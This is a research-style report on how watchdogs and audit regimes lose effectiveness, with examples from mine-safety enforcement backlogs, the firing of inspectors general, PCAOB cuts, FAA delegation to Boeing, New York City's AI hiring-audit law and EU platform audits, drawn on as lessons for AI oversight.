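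Three accidents killed 19 coal miners in the first five months of 2006, twelve of them at the Sago mine in West Virginia. Congress and the Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA) raised penalties sharply, and MSHA hired more inspectors. The companies began to contest far more of what the inspectors found. Joseph Main, the head of MSHA, gave Congress these figures in *Statement of Joseph A. Main* (2010):

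| Year | Penalties proposed | Share of violations contested | Citations contested | Contested citations resolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | $24.9 million | 6% | 7,200 | 7,182 |
| 2006 | $35.1 million | 7% | 10,036 | 6,071 |
| 2007 | $74.5 million | 15% | 19,546 | 7,574 |
| 2008 | $194.2 million | 24% | 46,792 | 13,456 |
| 2009 | $141.2 million | 27% | 46,526 | 20,393 |

In 2005 the system was just keeping up with new cases. By early 2010 about 82,000 violations were awaiting resolution, and contested cases that ended in 2009 had taken an average of 587 days. Ten corporations and the companies they controlled accounted for 39 percent of the contested violations.

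Companies benefited from delay because repeat violations carried higher penalties, and a contested violation didn't count as a repeat until the case was over. Cecil Roberts, the president of the miners' union, told Congress that the system "rewards operators that file contests" (Roberts, 2010).

Contesting citations could also hold off a much tougher sanction. Under a 1977 law, once MSHA notifies a mine that it has a "pattern of violations", each further serious violation requires withdrawing miners from the affected area. MSHA never managed to enforce this in 32 years, according to the U.S. Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *In 32 Years MSHA Has Never Successfully Exercised Its Pattern of Violations* (2010). One reason was MSHA's own 1990 rule, which counted only final citations toward a pattern. Commenters had warned that companies would respond by challenging every serious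 citation. MSHA kept the restriction because it thought companies facing such a severe sanction deserved clear notice.

Besides contested cases, MSHA's own caps on office workloads were an obstacle. From 2007 to 2009, its computer screening identified 89 mines with a possible pattern of violations. MSHA sent warnings to 68 of them, and its district managers recommended nine for the full sanction, but none received it. MSHA dropped ten coal mines from the screening list only because managers had capped the number of mines each office would take on.

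The companies also had some legitimate reasons to contest. In February 2008 MSHA suspended most of the informal meetings at which a company could settle a dispute before receiving a penalty, so more disagreements went to the commission. More than half of the coal inspectors had joined since July 2006, and companies complained of inconsistent citations. Main replied that only about 0.5 percent of citations were baseless, and that most disputes were about how serious a violation was. But inspectors' paperwork on seriousness was weak. At the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia, an internal MSHA review (2012) found that inspectors' notes did not support the "serious" label on more than half of the citations. The labels may still have been right, but the company had grounds to dispute them.

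### The queue and the Upper Big Branch disaster

In February 2010 Roberts warned Congress that the backlog could lead to another disaster like Sago, according to the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette's *UMW warns of backlog in safety cases* (2010). Six weeks later, an explosion at Upper Big Branch killed 29 miners. Claims Journal (2010) reported that the mine's operator was still disputing a $305 fine from January 2007 for letting combustible material build up.

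The official inquiries did not conclude that the backlog caused the Upper Big Branch disaster. In its internal review, MSHA blamed the mine's operator and its parent company, Massey Energy, for breaking basic safety rules. The companies had also hidden the danger by warning foremen that inspectors were coming, keeping hazards out of the official records and intimidating miners who might have reported them. The mine should have been on MSHA's latest list of mines with a possible pattern of violations, but the inspector general and MSHA's internal review both attributed its absence to a computer error, not to contested cases.

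George Fesak, who led the internal review, said there was "no evidence linking the actions of MSHA employees to this tragedy", although staff had compromised enforcement by not following the agency's own policies (quoted in ISHN's *MSHA inspectors failed to follow policy prior to UBB tragedy*). The reviewers worked for MSHA, so their finding that its staff did not contribute deserves some caution. Still, the case for a direct link between the queue and the explosion is weak. The queue is better evidence that MSHA's penalties had become much less effective across the industry.

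### Four years to shorten the queue

Money did not reduce the backlog right away. The number of open cases grew from 16,600 at the time of the explosion to 18,100 later that year, according to a report that the Society of Environmental Journalists circulated, because inspectors were issuing more citations and companies were fighting them harder.

The Federal Mine Safety and Health Review Commission and U.S. Department of Labor's *Joint Report on Backlog Reduction* (2015) describes how the two agencies finally reduced the backlog. In July 2010 Congress provided $22 million for this and other mine-safety work. The commission went from nine judges to 20, some of them part-time or on loan, and the Department of Labor hired 89 temporary staff, including 74 lawyers. They worked with mining experts who could approve settlements, and sometimes settled many cases with one company at once. Open cases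 fell from 18,190 in September 2010 to 6,278 in September 2014.

Fewer cases were also coming in. From 2010 to 2014, the number of violations MSHA cited fell by 30 percent, and the share that companies contested fell from 27 to 20 percent. In 2012 MSHA brought back early meetings, and by mid-2015 companies had chosen not to contest 54 percent of the violations discussed at them.

Waiting times improved much less, partly because resolving very old cases raises the average. The average case took 546 days at the 2011 peak and 459 in 2014, compared with about 230 before the surge. The size of the queue also does not reflect the terms of settlements, which can close a case quickly by reducing the penalty or the official seriousness of the violation.

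MSHA also removed one of the main rewards for delay. *Pattern of Violations* (MSHA, 2013) allowed it to count citations toward a pattern of violations while a company was still contesting them. Adding judges alone would have left that reward in place, and companies could have filled the queue again. An AI law that suspended tougher sanctions during every appeal would give developers the same reason to appeal.

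### Why harm is harder to count than delay

All three backlogs called for more staff, but at different times. England needed to train auditors years before the old ones retired. By the backlog arithmetic, FDA needed to exceed its previous inspection rate for a while. The mine commission needed a temporary increase in staff and fewer new cases. Official records show such differences well because they record when the problem began and how large it was, provided the agency keeps them. Most of MSHA's district managers told the inspector general that they had followed the normal retention rules and destroyed their early files on patterns of violations.

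The records are much weaker evidence that backlogs cause harm. Mining deaths fell to record lows of 52 in 2008 and 35 in 2009, while the queue was growing fastest. But inspections were also increasing, and companies had to fix hazards even while they contested the penalties, so deaths might have fallen further if the penalties had arrived on time.

The FDA figures are just as hard to interpret. Emily Cuddy, an economist at Duke University, and colleagues found that the share of inspections with the most serious result roughly doubled between 2019 and 2021, as Eglovitch (2023) reported in *FDA’s lack of onsite inspections may have compromised drug quality, study says*. But FDA was concentrating on suspicious factories at the time, and GAO found that the number of serious results did not rise and that their share returned to about its old level once routine inspections resumed. Cuddy and colleagues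 also found that compliance was worse when more time had passed since the last inspection. This is better evidence that delay matters, although the study measured compliance, not harm to patients.

The National Audit Office could show that English councils received financial warnings late, but not how much money earlier warnings would have saved. Kandrac and Schlusche could estimate the cost of losing supervisors because other districts kept theirs. The English audit crisis, the FDA pause and the mine-safety queue each affected a whole country at once, so there was no similar group under normal oversight to compare with.

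## Official records and inquiries: watchdogs that lost staff, independence or authority

Nobody intended the backlogs in England or at the FDA, but officials and legislators can also weaken an overseer by choosing to dismiss its leaders, cut its budget or let the auditee do some of the checking. These decisions leave its legal duty unchanged. Two American examples date from 2025 and 2026, and inquiries into two airliner crashes documented an older one in detail.

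### Dismissing the inspectors general

Congress created inspectors general in 1978, after Watergate, to look for waste, fraud and misconduct in federal departments. They work inside the departments they check, but department heads generally can't stop their audits. Since 2022, a president who wants to remove an inspector general has had to give Congress 30 days' notice and specific reasons. Congress added that rule because Donald Trump had dismissed inspectors general in 2020, according to The Washington Times (2025).

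On January 24, 2025, days into his second term, Trump dismissed 17 inspectors general without notice. They received identical two-sentence emails that cited "changing priorities", according to AM 920 The Answer's *Federal judge refuses to reinstate eight former inspectors general fired by Trump*. The administration's legal defense was that the Constitution lets a president remove executive officials. Ronald Reagan had set a precedent in 1981 by dismissing the inspectors general he inherited, though he later rehired some, and the rule requiring notice did not exist then.

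Eight of the 17 fired inspectors general sued. In September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes wrote that it was "obvious" that Trump had violated the law, as Spector reported for Reuters, but she refused to reinstate them. She reasoned that being unable to work for 30 days was not irreparable harm and that Trump could dismiss them again by giving notice, according to Bloomberg Government's *Inspectors General Fired by Trump Denied Order to Resume Work* (2025). She paused the case and left open the question of back pay. The notice rule could delay a dismissal and force a president to explain it, but it could not prevent one.

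### Fewer people and fewer reports

Inspectors general must report to Congress every six months on their work. *Oversight diminished* (2026), by the Partnership for Public Service, a nonprofit that studies the federal government, counts the audits and investigations in those reports. It compares October 2025 to March 2026 with each office's average for 2020 to 2024. The average change across Cabinet departments was a drop of 15 percent in audit reports and 25 percent in investigative reports. Eleven departments' offices issued fewer audits and two issued more.

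Staffing data from the government's personnel office show that the average office was 19 percent smaller in May 2026 than in December 2024. The three offices that lost the most staff also had the steepest declines in investigations:

| Inspector general's office | Change in staff | Change in investigative reports |
|---|---|---|
| Treasury | −31% | −55% |
| Education | −28% | −54% |
| Housing and Urban Development | −25% | −59% |

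These are rough measures. A review of one building counts the same as a review of a national program, and averaging by department gives a small office as much weight as a large one. A 43-day government shutdown also took up almost a quarter of the six months. The Partnership allows for the shutdown in discussing late reports, but not in these counts. The shutdown alone would not easily explain the large drop in investigations at the offices with the deepest staff cuts, although three offices is a small sample.

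The dismissals may also have reduced output, but the figures don't distinguish their effect from that of the staff losses. Only two Cabinet inspectors general kept their jobs, too few for a useful comparison.

The administration says it wants a more efficient and accountable government, but the Partnership sees little reason to think the offices became more efficient and published fewer but better reports. It also notes that Congress had, on average, declined to cut the offices' funding since fiscal year 2024, despite repeated requests from the administration. Their budgets alone would therefore not have shown the decline.

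The six-monthly reports for the period ending in September 2025 also took 106 days on average to reach the public, twice as long as usual. Homeland Security's report took nine months, about five more than the law allows, and its inspector general's office blamed shutdowns for part of the delay. An inspector general gives the report to the head of the department, who then has 30 days to send it to Congress and another 60 to publish it. A late report can therefore mean that the inspector general's office was short of staff or that the department held the report back. Most reports for the next half-year came out on a normal schedule.

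### Inspecting the auditors

Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. The board inspects the firms that audit listed companies. It inspects firms with more than 100 such clients every year and the rest at least every three years. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, appoints the board's members and approves its budget. Fees on listed companies and brokers mainly fund the board.

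Inspectors select finished audits and review parts of the work. Their most serious finding is that the auditor did not have enough evidence for its opinion when it signed. This resembles a back-check, although the inspectors review the auditor's files and do not repeat the audit. These are the shares of inspected audits with such a deficiency:

| Inspection year | All firms | Four largest firms |
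|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 29% | 12% |
| 2021 | 34% | 16% |
| 2022 | 40% | 26% |
| 2023 | 46% | 26% |
| 2024 | 39% | 20% |
| 2025 | – | 8% |

The figures up to 2024 come from Thomson Reuters' *Audit deficiency rate drops in 2024 in sign of improvement* (2025) and *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year* (2025). The 2025 figure comes from Ho and Flook's *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (2026). The 39 percent for 2024 was an estimate because the board had not finished all of its reports.

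Inspectors mostly choose audits that look risky, so the deficiency rates do not describe audits in general. A deficiency also does not mean that a company's accounts were wrong. The Center for Audit Quality, which represents the audit industry, notes in *PCAOB Inspection Reports* that only one of 312 audits reviewed in 2025 led to a company correcting its published accounts.

### The attempt to abolish the board

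In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted 215 to 214 for a budget bill that would have abolished the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) and moved its work to the SEC. The Senate's parliamentarian ruled in June that abolishing the board was a policy change, not a budget measure, and so would need 60 votes, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *Elimination of PCAOB can’t remain in budget bill, Senate official rules*. The provision was then dropped.

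In support of a merger, Project 2025, a conservative plan for a second Trump term, called the board "ineffective, costly, opaque and largely impervious to reform", CFO Dive reported. The White House had earlier proposed a merger, noting that the SEC could already discipline accountants and that Congress controls the SEC's spending but not the board's fees, according to Accounting Today's *White House proposes folding PCAOB into SEC by 2022*. Christina Ho, then a board member, argued in Thomson Reuters' *Board member Ho eliminating PCAOB may have positive outcomes* (2025) that keeping the two bodies separate makes the board focus on audit procedure while the SEC looks at whether the accounts themselves are reliable.

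Ho's point is serious, because investors care about the accounts rather than the auditor's paperwork. The savings are less impressive. Senate Republicans expected to save about $771 million over ten years, or roughly a fifth of the board's budget each year, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *PCAOB Gets New Life—For Now—Thanks to the Senate’s Nonpartisan Referee*. The SEC would have needed money for the rest of the work. Its chairman, Paul Atkins, conceded to a senator that the SEC had $100 million in savings to cover a $400 million budget, though he said it "won't miss a beat" (Roland, 2025, *US SEC’s Atkins acknowledges $300 million shortfall in absorbing PCAOB*).

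The SEC had also lost staff, 15 percent overall and 40 percent in some divisions, including its accounting office, according to Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB slashes 2026 budget, board member salaries in historic move*. A group of scholars argued in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Shadow SEC* (2025) that the board could probably be cheaper or better run, but that nobody had made the case for abolishing it.

### New leaders and less money

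The SEC could change the board's leadership without Congress. The chair, Erica Williams, left in July 2025 at Atkins's request. The SEC later replaced all but one of the five members and chose Demetrios Logothetis, a retired partner of the audit firm EY, as chair. JD Supra's *SEC Installs New Chair and Board Members at Auditor Watchdog, PCAOB* notes that a new administration often changes the board's members. Their staggered terms should make such changes gradual, but did not prevent this one.

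The PCAOB's budget for 2026 is $362.1 million, 9.4 percent less than in 2025, and the board planned to cut its staff from 864 to 817. The PCAOB's *Statement in Support of the Board’s 2026 Budget* defends the cut as continuing savings already under way and leaving enough money for every inspection the law requires. *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027* (Umesh, 2026) reports that the board has approved $350 million for 2027, which the SEC still has to approve.

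Ho wanted deeper cuts. In PCAOB's *Statement on the Adoption of the 2026 Budget*, she said that the budget had grown by about 40 percent from 2022 to 2025 and that the board had underspent it by an average of more than 7 percent a year since 2018. Both facts suggest that the cut did less damage than its size implies. She also argued that if rising deficiency rates had justified more inspectors, falling rates should justify fewer. That argument is weaker because the rate, like FDA's violation counts, would also fall if inspectors became less thorough, and by Ho's reasoning the board should then cut inspectors again.

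The loss of experience may matter more than the budget. *PCAOB chief auditor Barbara Vanich to depart* (Hagy, 2026) reported that the chief auditor, who leads the board's work on audit standards, was due to leave in July 2026 after 17 years. In August the board said it would close its investor advocate's office (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*). In May it had been considering deep cuts to its inspection staff, according to a Financial Times story excerpted in Going Concern's *Friday Footnotes* (2026).

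Enforcement had already dropped in 2025, when the board brought 37 disciplinary actions, down from 51, and its fines fell by half to about $17.6 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026). The board completed most of the 37 before Williams left. Some of the cases it no longer brought may have been minor, since Ho calculated that 27 percent of earlier orders concerned violations such as failing to file forms.

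### Checking systems instead of audits

Logothetis also wants inspectors to start with a firm's quality-control system, meaning how it trains, supervises and corrects its auditors, and to use individual audits mainly to test that system. Today they review a sample of audits and infer how well the firm is run. In *PCAOB Chairman Logothetis Delivers Remarks at USC SEC Financial Reporting Conference*, he gives the example of Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, where the right accounting answer did not reliably prevail even when people knew it. He says inspectors will still review audits and may look at more of them.

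That is a reasonable diagnosis, but the change could make the board's work harder to judge from outside. By law, the board's criticisms of a firm's quality control stay secret if the firm fixes the problems within a year. Logothetis says he does not intend to make findings less visible. If inspectors changed how they choose audits, new deficiency rates would also be hard to compare with old ones.

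In June 2026 the board also proposed to drop a rule that would have required the largest firms to hire an outside expert to evaluate their quality control, according to Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*. Firms had complained about the cost of the new quality-control standard. Relying more on firms' quality-control systems is a poor reason to reduce outside checks on them.

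### Whether to believe the 8 percent

The deficiency rate in PCAOB inspections of the four largest audit firms fell from 20 percent to 8 percent in one year, just as the regulator's leadership was changing. George Kramer, a lawyer who worked at the PCAOB for 12 years, doubts that the firms improved that much. In *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026), he argues that the earlier trend would have led to a rate of 14 to 17 percent, and that chance is very unlikely to explain the difference.

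Kramer also found oddities in how the board issued its reports. In 2025 the board dated all four reports the same day and published them in March with a study of why audits had improved. In 2026 the dates spanned nine weeks, and the board published the reports in August without such a study. Firms can challenge draft findings in private, and Kramer suspects that some firms persuaded the board to remove findings. EY's rate fell the most, from 28 to 5 percent, and both the chair and his chief of staff used to work there. Kramer acknowledges that all this is speculative.

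There is also evidence of real improvement. The board's previous acting chair had already announced better preliminary results in 2025, before the new members arrived, though that does not establish how much better they were. Among the next two firms, BDO's rate fell from 60 to 34 percent and Grant Thornton's from 48 to 33 percent. EY credits a $1 billion investment in technology and staff, according to Accounting Today's *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements*. The board's inspectors were not lenient everywhere, since they still faulted 66 percent of the brokerage audits they reviewed in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026).

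Audit regulators worldwide saw no similar improvement. The share of inspected audits with findings rose from 34 to 35 percent, according to Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems* (2026), though these regulators inspect different firms under different rules. Comparing the draft findings with the published ones would be the best test. The drafts are confidential, but Kramer notes that the firms may show them to clients' audit committees and that Congress could probably demand them.

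Brundage and colleagues recommend a similar nonprofit "auditor of auditors" for AI, whose standards the government would approve. Officials could weaken it, or a government AI institute, without changing the law if they were free to replace its leaders or cut its budget.

### Letting Boeing's employees certify Boeing's aircraft

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) decides whether a new aircraft design is safe, but it has long let manufacturers' employees do some of the work on its behalf. It used to approve many of these employees individually. Under a program it created in 2005, it instead authorizes a company, which selects and manages the employees. Boeing joined the program in 2009.

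The practical case for delegation is strong. Daniel Elwell, then the FAA's acting head, told the Senate in March 2019 that doing everything in-house would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. Manufacturers also know their own designs best. But a delegate acts for the FAA while depending on the manufacturer for pay and promotion.

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor reading activated software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the nose down. The Transportation Department's inspector general later reviewed the certification and found that the FAA had delegated 79 of the aircraft's 91 certification plans to Boeing by November 2016. Boeing first presented MCAS as a small addition to an existing system. When it later made MCAS more powerful at low speeds, it did not submit certification documents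 about the change to the FAA. Some FAA test pilots knew of the change, but key FAA engineers said they did not.

The House transportation committee's final report on the 737 MAX (2020) gives evidence that delegates lacked independence. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 percent of the delegates who responded perceived undue pressure, and 29 percent worried about what would happen if they reported it. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator and called the result catastrophic. Boeing delegates knew this, but nobody told the FAA. The committee also found that FAA managers had overruled their own engineers in Boeing's favor on other safety questions.

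An international panel of aviation authorities concluded in 2019 that the FAA had too few specialists involved to assess MCAS properly. The FAA office that oversaw Boeing's roughly 1,500 delegates had a few dozen staff.

### What hindsight does to an inquiry

Inquiries can obtain emails, test results and testimony that outsiders never see, so they are good at establishing who knew what and when. But, as with the Jarratt meat plant, they are much worse at showing how often the same conditions cause no harm. The committee's investigators knew that MCAS had caused the crashes, so a worrying simulator session stood out to them, though in 2012 it had been one result among a great many.

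Delegation also had a good record before the MAX. American airlines had been exceptionally safe for years while the FAA relied on delegates. An expert committee appointed by the transportation secretary concluded in January 2020 that the system was effective and should continue with improvements. Neither inquiry could compare the MAX with the same aircraft certified entirely by the FAA, and an FAA engineer who received the same incomplete documents might have approved it too. The evidence that Boeing's delegates were under pressure is therefore stronger than the evidence that delegation caused the crashes.

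### After the 2020 reform

Congress kept delegation but changed its terms in December 2020. The FAA must now approve individual delegates at large manufacturers and give them an FAA adviser. Companies must disclose safety-critical information, and they face fines if managers interfere with a delegate's work. The FAA must also check a manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react before delegating work on a critical design feature.

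The results have been mixed. An expert review required by the law reported in February 2024 that Boeing had reorganized its delegates to shield them from managers, but that retaliation was still possible, for example through pay. A month earlier, a fuselage panel had blown out of a new 737 MAX in flight because Boeing had not reinstalled the bolts that held it. The department's inspector general made 16 recommendations in *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues Are Not Effective* (2024). Trump dismissed the inspector general three months later.

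In September 2025 the FAA proposed fining Boeing $3.1 million, partly because an employee had allegedly pressed a delegate to approve a 737 MAX that the delegate thought did not meet the standards. The ban on interference had not prevented the alleged pressure, but it gave the FAA grounds for a penalty. The same month, the FAA began to let Boeing issue final safety certificates for some new aircraft again, with Boeing and FAA inspectors alternating weeks. The FAA argued that this would free its inspectors to watch the production line, where problems begin.

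### How the mechanisms differ

Dismissing a watchdog's leader is quick and easy for the public to notice. It leaves the staff and legal powers in place, so a determined successor could carry on, but they would know what happened to their predecessor. A budget cut is equally public but harder to interpret. The PCAOB had money it wasn't spending, and the inspectors general lost a fifth of their staff even though their funding was not cut on average.

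A loss of expertise may not show up in an overseer's budget or headcount, and new money does not replace it quickly, as the savings-and-loan regulator learned after its move to Dallas. Delegation can even make an overseer look healthier. Boeing's delegates did work that the FAA could not have done alone, so the FAA could be short of engineers without having a backlog.

An overseer can also keep its staff and independence but have no power to make anyone act on its reports. Federal departments must respond formally to an inspector general's audit findings, but they can agree with a recommendation and then take years to carry it out. The Transportation Department's inspector general criticized the FAA's oversight of delegates in 2011 and again in 2015, when the inspector general found that the agency had no effective way to decide how many staff it needed or where the risks were greatest. In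 2021, after the 737 MAX crashes, the inspector general found that the FAA still had not based its oversight of delegates on risk. The 2011 and 2015 reports are especially good evidence because they were written before the crashes and could not have been influenced by hindsight.

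## What the first audit mandates for technology companies have produced

Governments have made some technology companies submit to outside audits, which are closer precedents for AI than the oversight of meat plants or aircraft. New York City requires bias audits of automated hiring tools. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, has ordered companies such as Facebook to undergo privacy assessments. The European Union requires yearly audits of the largest online platforms. The FTC's orders are the oldest, but New York City's law is the easiest to judge because both academics and state auditors have checked how it works.

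### A duty that employers can decide they don't have

New York City's Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023. It applies to employers that use an "automated employment decision tool" to screen candidates for jobs or promotions. They must tell candidates about the tool, have an independent auditor check it for bias every year and post a summary of the results on their website. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

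The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex and racial group, and then compares the groups:

impact ratio = group's selection rate / selection rate of the most selected group

If a tool advances 60 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, the impact ratio for women is 0.45 / 0.60 = 0.75. American regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and still comply with it, although other discrimination laws would apply.

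The law covers a tool only if it "substantially assists" or replaces human judgment. Under the city's rules, a tool does so if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Consumer Reports' *New Research* says companies essentially decide for themselves whether they meet this definition. One employer could need an audit while another using the same tool does not, because the second gives more weight to its recruiters' opinions.

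Wright and colleagues' *Null Compliance* (2024) shows that this discretion makes compliance hard to measure. About five months after the law took effect, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers as if they were looking for work. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. An outsider can't tell whether an employer that posted no audit doesn't use such a tool, has decided that its tool falls outside the law, or is breaking the law. The 5 percent that posted audits can't be treated as a compliance rate, because nobody knows how many of the 391 the law covers.

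Employers also have a financial reason to decide that the law doesn't cover them. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum fine at $547,500 a year, but a published audit that shows bias could help someone bring a far more expensive discrimination case.

### What the published audits contained

For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues tried to collect every audit that employers, software vendors and auditors had published under the law up to November 2024. The search took hundreds of hours and turned up 116 audits in 44 reports. These covered about 2 percent of Fortune 500 companies, although an industry report found that over 98 percent of those companies use software to track applicants. Some of that software probably falls outside the law.

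Many of the audits could not have revealed much. The law lets an auditor pool data from several employers that use the same tool, so readers often could not tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the audit. About one in six reports used "test data" instead of real applications. In at least one case, the auditor made up applicants' scores with a random number generator.

Missing data were a more common problem. In 83 percent of the audits, some applicants had not given their race or sex, and auditors left them out of the calculation. To see how much this could matter, Gerchick and colleagues worked out the range of possible results. If a group has *a* known applicants, of whom the tool selected *s*, and another *x* applicants are of unknown background, then

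s / (a + x) ≤ true selection rate ≤ (s + x) / (a + x)

Suppose the tool selected 40 of a group's 100 known applicants, and half of those in the group with the highest selection rate. The audit would report an impact ratio of 0.8. With 50 more applicants of unknown background, the true ratio could be anywhere from 0.53 to 1.2. By the same calculation, in the worst case, where all the missing applicants belong to one group, 70 percent of the published ratios might really have been below 0.8. If the missing applicants were spread among the groups in the same way as the known applicants, the figure would be 28 percent.

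Auditors did report unfavorable results, and just over half of the audits contained at least one ratio below 0.8. These results seem to have had few consequences, partly because the law does not require an employer to fix or stop using a biased tool.

### Two complaints in two years

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relies mainly on complaints to enforce the law. It had received none by January 2024, according to NYSSCPA's *New York City's Law for Disclosure of AI in Hiring Falls Short* (2024). New York State's comptroller later audited the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and found that it had received two complaints about hiring tools, Hoodline (2026) reported.

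A low number of complaints is weak evidence that employers are following the law, because most applicants have no way of knowing whether a covered tool rejected them. Complaining was also difficult. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75 percent of the state auditors' test calls to the city's public help line never reached the department. One caller was told to take the complaint to the employer, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

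The state auditors also repeated the department's review of 32 companies' published audits. The department had found one problem, while the state auditors found at least 17 potential problems, including doubts about the independence of the companies' auditors and about the data. DLA Piper reports that the department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office, which could have supplied the expertise.

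These are potential violations, and the department might have been able to explain some of them. But the sample may understate the problem, because its 32 companies came from lists of those that had already published an audit, which left out employers that should have posted one and didn't.

The department replied that there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it lacked the resources to do much more than respond to complaints. It accepted ten of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It would not study why it received so few complaints, set up a process to find violations that nobody had complained about, or fully investigate the 17 potential problems. Without that work, the department's claim is hard to test. Timko and Schmidt still expect more consistent enforcement, though their firm, DCI Consulting, sells these audits and would benefit from it.

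### Weak from the start

Enforcement of Local Law 144 was never strong, so the law doesn't fit the definition of decay. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection told the City Council in June 2025 that hiring tools were still outside its usual scope and that it would continue with an "education-first" approach. Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action by then, and the comptroller found that such actions had been rare.

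Employers' compliance may be declining. Of the 25 audit reports from 2023 that Gerchick and colleagues found, only 13 had a successor in 2024, although the law requires a new audit every year. Some of the successors appeared to reuse data from the same period as the first audit. But the missing successors are another case of null compliance, since those employers may have stopped using the tool.

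A weak regime can also improve. The department has a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who used to run consumer protection at the FTC, and the mayor has given it more money and staff. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) expects more aggressive enforcement and advises companies to list the automated hiring tools they use. A City Council bill, reported by Hoodline, would create an office to take complaints online and recommend enforcement. These changes could fix the department's inattention, but they would not extend the law to tools that employers can define as outside its scope. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) says that the law appears to cover too little to change employers' behavior meaningfully.

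### Facebook's privacy assessments

The FTC often settles privacy cases with an order that lasts 20 years. Its 2012 order against Facebook followed charges that the company had shared information after telling users they could keep it private. The order required Facebook to obtain an outside assessment of its privacy program every two years. Facebook chose and paid the assessor, the accounting firm PwC, although the FTC had to approve the choice.

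Facebook designed the privacy program and described its own controls, and PwC, the assessor, then gave an opinion only on whether those controls were working. An assessor could do this honestly and still miss a danger that the controls did not address.

In its report for February 2015 to February 2017, PwC concluded that Facebook's controls were effective enough to give reasonable assurance of privacy. During that period, Facebook learned that an app developer had passed data on many of its users to Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm. The public learned the scale of this in March 2018 from journalists and a former employee of the firm. The FTC later alleged that Facebook had violated the 2012 order, partly by failing to maintain a reasonable privacy program. Facebook agreed in 2019 to pay $5 billion to settle the case.

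This regime was also weakly designed, since PwC's first assessment, in 2013, had been favorable too. The FTC then repaired parts of it in a 2019 order. Under the order, the assessor must gather and test its own evidence and may not rely primarily on what Facebook's management says. Facebook may not mislead the assessor, and the FTC can remove an assessor it finds unsatisfactory. Around the same time, the FTC made similar changes to its data-security orders, requiring assessors to identify the evidence behind their conclusions and keep their documents for the FTC to inspect.

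In May 2023 the FTC said that the new assessor had found several gaps and weaknesses in Facebook's privacy program, and it cited them when it proposed tighter restrictions. Facebook's parent company, Meta, disputed the accusations and challenged the proceedings in court. The assessment was less flattering than earlier ones, which suggests that the new terms helped, though the company's practices and the FTC's interest in them had changed too. Facebook still pays the assessor under the new order. As in the Gujarat audit market, that may matter less once someone other than the company can reject the auditor and require real evidence. However, these changes came only after seven years and a worldwide scandal.

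### Yearly audits of the largest platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act applies its strictest rules to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 37 requires these companies to pay for an independent audit every year. The audit covers duties such as handling users' complaints and assessing the risks the service poses to society. The company chooses the auditor, which must be free of conflicts of interest and may not audit the same service for more than ten years. Ten years is long enough for an auditor to develop the kind of over-familiarity suspected among the FDA's medical device investigators.

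Companies published the first audit reports in late 2024. Large accounting firms did much of the auditing. EY audited Meta and Google, for example, and KPMG audited TikTok. X, formerly Twitter, hired FTI Consulting. Wikipedia's operator hired Holistic AI, a specialist company that also produced a fifth of the New York hiring reports collected by Gerchick and colleagues.

For each duty, the auditor reaches a conclusion that is positive, positive with comments, or negative. A single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative, so a platform that fails one duty gets the same overall result as one that fails twenty. Overall opinions are therefore a poor way to track a platform from year to year. Conclusions on individual duties are more informative, but auditors can also leave a duty without a conclusion if they explain why. As with England's council audits, a fall in negative conclusions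 would be good news only if auditors had not left more duties without a conclusion instead.

Even the conclusions on individual duties depend on what the auditor chose to measure. Burnat and Davidson argue that the EU's rules are often clearer about how frequently a company must report than about how it should construct the sample behind its figures. In one of their simulations, a company makes five estimates of its fairness score each round and reports the highest. If the estimates typically vary by about four percentage points around the truth, this overstates the score by 4.65 points on average, even though none of the estimates is made up. A required minimum sample would limit some forms of gaming, but they note that it could wrongly flag services with few users, and that companies might challenge any particular minimum in court.

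Outside researchers can provide a partial check. The Act also makes platforms report to a public database when they remove or restrict content, and two studies cited by Burnat and Davidson found persistent inconsistencies in those reports. Burnat and Davidson's earlier work describes how X, Reddit, TikTok and Meta restricted researchers' access to data. None of this research tests the yearly audits directly, but it gives auditors a reason to verify the platforms' figures instead of accepting them.

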